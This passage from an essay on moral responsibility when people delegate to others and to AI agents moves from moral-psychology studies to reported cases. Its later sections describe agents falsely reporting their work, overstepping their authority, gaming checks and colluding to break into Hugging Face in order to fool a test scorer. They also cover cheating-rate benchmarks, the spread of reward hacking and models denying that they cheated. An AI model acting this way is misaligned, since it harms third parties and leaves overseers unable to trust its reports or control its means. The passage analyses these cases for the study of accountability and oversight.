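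Feltz and May describe a more favourable possibility, that contact helps people notice that someone is being used. In their comparison, we must open our eyes to see that an apple is red, but opening them does not make it red. Similarly, the shove might draw attention to a wrong that was there all along. They add that defenders of double effect do not usually think the distinction is so hard to notice.

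Averages may also hide disagreement. Feltz and May point out that a gap of about half a standard deviation could arise if half of people drew a sharp distinction between means and side effects and the other half drew none. Ordinary opinion would then be split between the two sides of the philosophical dispute. In several studies of euthanasia, whether a doctor intended a patient's death or only foresaw it made no difference to people's judgments. Those judgments depended most on whether the patient had asked to die, which is closer to Kleingeld's emphasis on consent than to double effect.

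A different explanation is that people refuse to sacrifice the man because refusing makes them look like good companions. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed the sacrifice seemed less trustworthy and less attractive as partners. This should matter most where lost friends are hard to replace. In the 23 countries with suitable data, people were less willing to sacrifice the man where new relationships were harder to form, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Countries differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

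People can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) describes research among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. The researchers thought many of them feared that the man's relatives would take revenge, which is a worry about consequences that a consequentialist could share. In the Nicaraguan village that Winking and Koster studied themselves, people were unusually willing to accept the sacrifice. There was no clear difference between pushing a man and using a switch, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

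The order that Awad found in all 42 countries doesn't show where the judgements come from. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) argues that a shared order need not come from basic mental processes, since cultures can also share norms.

The trust explanation weakens the case for means constraints less than it may seem to. A person who won't sacrifice others is a good partner partly because she won't sacrifice you. The tenant would have the same reason to prefer a manager who refuses to frighten people even when it would be useful. A consequentialist can reply that this makes the refusal a valuable habit, which can still give the wrong answer in a particular case. More ratings would not settle this disagreement, but the existing ones do undermine the common inference that people's strong reaction to the footbridge case is a reaction to using people.

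### Effort that produces nothing

Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *The Moralization of Effort*, ran eight studies with 5,502 participants, covering paid work, fitness and charity fundraising. Participants judged people who made more effort to have better moral character, even when the extra effort produced nothing more. Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, replicated one of these studies in Germany and Mexico.

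Azim Shariff, who worked on the original studies, gives the example of a medical scribe whose hospital acquires software that does his job equally well. He can stop working and be paid until his contract ends, or carry on typing. People think the scribe who carries on is less competent, but warmer and more moral.

Admiring the scribe is odd if only results matter, since nobody benefits from his typing. Celniker and colleagues think it makes sense as a way to choose partners. We rarely know how a stranger will behave when a shared task gets difficult, and someone who works hard for no reward probably won't leave us to do everything. If so, people who admire the scribe are making a reasonable guess about him, whether or not the typing itself has any value.

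Someone who thinks effort has moral value of its own could accept all this and say that people are also right to admire it. But the signalling explanation has an advantage here that it lacked with means, because nobody has a complaint against a scribe who stops doing pointless work, as a man who falls through a trap door does. If the owner spends three weekends writing letters that her manager could have written as well in an hour, she may look more conscientious, but the tenant gains nothing. Admiring effort can also do harm, for example if a hospital keeps a slow procedure because the staff who use it seem more dedicated.

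### Handing personal tasks to AI

Scott Claessens and his colleagues Veitch and Everett found that people think less of those who hand certain tasks to AI. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (University of Kent, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used tools such as ChatGPT for various tasks. Participants disapproved most of using AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and far less of using it for computer code and daily schedules. They thought that people who used AI for personal messages were lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

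Participants thought so even when the user finished the message personally, had good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. This is a small problem for the idea that effort is only a signal. A signal should matter less when we have better information about what it signals, and someone who openly explains a good reason for getting help gives us some of that information. Participants may not have believed the reasons, or they may have thought that a love letter should take some effort regardless of what that effort reveals about the writer.

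For an apology, the two readings are almost the same. If the owner has software write her apology, the tenant has less evidence that she cares about what happened, which makes the apology worse. People who disapprove of her are then responding to more than her reputation. Disapproval is harder to defend when a shy man gets help with his wedding vows, reads every line and means it.

Much of the objection to AI help with personal messages seems to be an objection to help in general. In one experiment, 208 people imagined a close friend sending them support, advice or birthday wishes. They thought the friend had made less effort if AI had helped with the message, but they also reacted badly to help from another person. This suggests that results about AI users should not automatically be attributed to a dislike of machines.

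In another experiment, with 647 participants, people formed much worse impressions of a sender when they learned that AI had written the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender about as favourably as if the message were entirely human, even though many participants used such tools themselves. The penalty therefore falls mainly on people who admit to using AI, which gives others who use it a reason not to disclose it.

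Knowing that AI did a task can also change how people feel about it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed people identical slogans labeled as written by either a human or AI. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that the AI label made the task feel only slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. But it reduced the share of people who offered a slogan of their own by 3.4 percentage points, from about 26%. This fits the worry about an achievement gap, though the study measured motivation, not whether anyone had achieved less.

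### Blame comes more easily than credit

In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and tells the vice-president to go ahead. Of the people who heard this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. Only 23% of them said the chairman helped it intentionally. People also blamed the chairman a lot for the harm but praised him very little for the benefit.

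The chairman is a principal, and his attitude is much like that of the owner who said "whatever it takes". People may be right to treat the two stories differently, since the owner's indifference was also enough for blame but not for credit.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that a careless user of AI can deserve blame for a harmful text, but may have done too little to deserve credit for a good one. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text alone, with an ordinary AI model, or with a model trained on that person's earlier writing.

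Users generally got more credit if the model had learned from their own writing, presumably because more of the result seemed to be theirs. This made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. Using AI did not protect people from blame, and British participants blamed people more for a harmful text if they had used AI than if they had written it unaided.

Human delegates seem to affect blame differently than text generators do. In the money games, principals were treated more leniently when another person had chosen the unfair split, and in Coffman's study of mosquito nets, people also got less credit when they acted through a charity. The difference would make sense if people think a human delegate can take some of the blame and a text generator can't. To test this properly, researchers would need to give people the same harmful letter and vary only whether a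 secretary or a program had drafted it.

### Who expects to answer for an AI agent

TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does* reported on 10 November 2026 that one in seven people in Britain feared AI agents could get them into legal trouble. Many would blame the agent's designer rather than accept responsibility themselves if their agent broke the law.

The other six in seven don't necessarily believe they are safe, since some may never intend to use an agent and others may not have thought about it. Fearing legal trouble is also different from believing one would deserve it. A careful user might worry about an unfair lawsuit, while a careless one might not worry at all.

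The designer is sometimes to blame, but if Blomberg is right about the pie model, that would not excuse an owner who had read a forged letter and let it go out. People polled about their own agents also have an interest in the answer, unlike participants who judge a stranger. A landlord who would blame the designer for her own agent's forgery might feel differently if her bank's agent had forged a letter to her.

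## What AI agents have done when left to choose the means

Experiments show how people instruct machines in small, artificial tasks, while records of real systems show what some machines did when the goal was commercially or militarily important. A well-documented incident proves that a delegate can do something its principal never spelled out. It can't show how often this happens, because people rarely write up tasks that went smoothly. It also seldom shows who is to blame, which depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it.

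### Fares, rents and reviews

Köbis and colleagues mention three commercial cases. In one, ride-hailing algorithms set to maximize profit prompted drivers to relocate to create surge pricing, the higher fares that passengers pay when cars are scarce. If ten of the fifteen free cars in a district drive away, fares there can rise even though no more people want a ride. But a system might also move drivers for a legitimate reason, such as to meet demand at a stadium before a match ends, so the instructions alone would not show whether it was creating a shortage to raise fares.

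In the second case, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. The department alleged that competing landlords fed private information about their leases into the software, which used it to recommend prices to all of them. A landlord who wanted more income could therefore benefit from her rivals' information without contacting them. Köbis and colleagues describe this as unlawful price-fixing, but RealPage denied breaking the law. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, it admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to train its software only on private data at least a year old.

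The third case involved Rytr, a writing tool that could generate product reviews. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2024 complaint that the tool filled its reviews with specific details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews. Two of the five commissioners objected that people could also use the tool to draft honest reviews. The Commission banned the company from selling the service in December 2024, then withdrew the order a year later, saying that the complaint had not met the law's requirements. The regulator thus reached opposite conclusions about whether the company was at fault for the same behavior by its software.

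These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that machines invent their own means. RealPage's engineers decided what data the software would use, so landlords could have learned its method by asking. Rytr comes closer, since nobody at the company wrote the false details. But a user who posted them could tell by reading the review that it described things that never happened.

### What users complain about

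A much larger collection of cases comes from people who use AI agents at work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and left out complaints that the agent simply wasn't capable enough. After reading a sample, they used an AI model to search the rest. The model found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

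| What the agent did | Share of failures | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early | 29.0% | Apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Ignored instructions or departed from the plan | 26.8% | Did something else after the user approved its plan |
| Gave a false account of its work, tools or sources | 17.3% | Reported updating a file that it had not updated |
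| Misjudged how much authority it had | 15.7% | Rewrote a document when asked only for advice |
| Flattered the user or sounded too certain | 6.8% | Agreed with all feedback |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% | Revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passed a check without doing the job | 1.9% | Closed support requests before customers confirmed a fix |

The largest category of failure was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%). Most of these failures hurt the principal. An agent stuck in a loop wastes the owner's money but doesn't harm her tenant. The failures most likely to hurt other people, such as exposing private information or bypassing a security control (1.3%), made up a small part of the total.

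That may be because the posts come from principals. A tenant who receives a forged letter is unlikely to describe it in a forum for programmers, and he may not even know that software wrote it. The 4,367 posts are about 2.7% of the collection, but this does not imply that agents fail in 2.7% of tasks, since posts don't correspond to tasks and people rarely post about a job that went well.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the results show that such records are an unreliable guide to how often failures happen. Only 36 users described a specific failure when asked to recall one. Nobody mentioned flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who read a description of it said they had experienced it. The number of Reddit reports in a category had almost no relation to how many people in the survey had experienced that kind of failure. Users also expected the most serious failures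 to be the hardest to notice, so the worst cases may be missing from the record most often.

The evidence about supervision is descriptive rather than quantitative. One Reddit user complained of having to "babysit" most of an agent's actions, which took several times longer than doing the job alone. In the survey, the most common long-term remedy was writing better instructions (36% of remedies). Others restricted what the agent could do without asking, or checked its work by hand. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the repair personally, and from then on inspected every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant still called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Perhaps the agent saved enough time on other tasks to make up for this, or perhaps people don't count supervision when they judge whether delegating is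 worthwhile.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents choosing harmful means is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into target software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said the agent would fail if it used any other route.

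OpenAI had therefore set an end and limited the means, but it imposed the limit to make the test a fair measure of skill, not to protect anyone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

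According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind the break-in, it said they had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. They had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier, and they gained nothing from the break-in.

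This is a problem for a principal who hopes to control the means by announcing that she will check them. The agents treated the limit as another test to pass and worked hard to make a forbidden method look like the permitted one. If the owner of the flat tells her agent that she will reject unlawful letters, she may get lawful letters or letters that only look lawful. A dishonest human manager might do the same, though he would have to worry about the consequences if she found out.

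Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed, calling the message "authorization". On Garcia-Godinez's view, the agent that posted it could not authorize the attack, because no agent had any right to Hugging Face's servers. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

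OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both can be true, because a company can be responsible for the conditions in which its software acts without directing each step. Its more specific admissions matter more to blame. It had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. Monitoring it already ran on other work would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. If blame depends on foresight and available precautions, these facts count against OpenAI, and California's suit relies on similar facts.

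METR did not try to settle that question. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of the safeguards from the review, and its evidence came almost entirely from one week in July. The investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The overall account is still credible because OpenAI's own report agrees with most of it, but what particular agents were trying to do is less certain.

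### What a cheating rate means for 100 tasks

Tests can produce rates that incident records can't, because testers count every run. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

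The rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Claude and Grok in the table below. The last two columns show what each rate would mean for a principal who delegates 100 tasks, assuming the rate applies to her tasks and the tasks are independent.

| Model | Cheating rate in the tests | Chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks | Chance that one gets through if she catches nine in ten |
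|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Over 99% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Over 99% | 85% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Even with the best model, she would more likely than not get at least one cheat, and with the worst she should expect about 63. Choosing a better model and checking its work both help a great deal, but checking can't make up for a model that cheats half the time.

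These figures come from tests, not deployments, and may not transfer to actual work. An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A principal whose 100 tasks all resembled that one scenario could expect 20 cases of cheating, while someone with different tasks might see none.

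The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs on hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The same model's rate on the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier was 86%. Instructions also affect the rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on hacking challenges and found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although stricter wording made four models cheat more. A principal who says "whatever it takes" should probably expect more cheating than one who lists what she forbids.

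The 100 tasks are also not always independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the owner's agents share a record of past letters, one successful lie to a tenant could become the usual method. Deleting the lie from the record might protect the other tenants better than marking it as forbidden.

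It is also unclear what cheating on small tasks implies about large ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model will cause worse trouble when more is at stake. Research Anthropic published in August gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But some models may be more careful about wrongs that are easier to recognize, as they seemed to be with tax evasion. A rate of 0.8% would also be impressive for a letting agent, and the tests don't show that a human contractor would do better than the best models.

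To find out how often her agent cheats, a principal has to check its work or a record it could not alter, because she cannot rely on asking the agent. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when questioned, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### The Minab school strike

In the cases so far, no person approved the harmful step, but in military targeting a person is supposed to. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, Palantir's AI system for helping to prepare targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance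 on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

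The dispute is partly about what counts as a human decision when a system has prepared the choice. The pace alone does not show that approval was a formality. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 officers had been reviewing targets at any one time, each could have spent nearly half an hour per target.

It matters more whether the person approving a strike could discover a mistake. If outdated records still described a school as a military building, an officer who checked the target only against those records would approve it as readily after half an hour as after a minute. An officer with a photograph from that week and the authority to stop the strike might have saved the children. Similarly, the owner of the flat can read every letter her agent drafts and still approve a false one if the agent is her only source of information about the tenant.

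Palantir's denial and the press accounts could both be true, since software can work as designed on outdated information. Of the explanations in those accounts, outdated intelligence would implicate whoever had to keep it current, ignored warnings would implicate those who received them, and overreliance on AI would implicate the commanders who decided how officers should use the system. To choose between them, the public would need to know what the officer who approved the strike could see, who had raised doubts, and whether anyone had time to act on those doubts.
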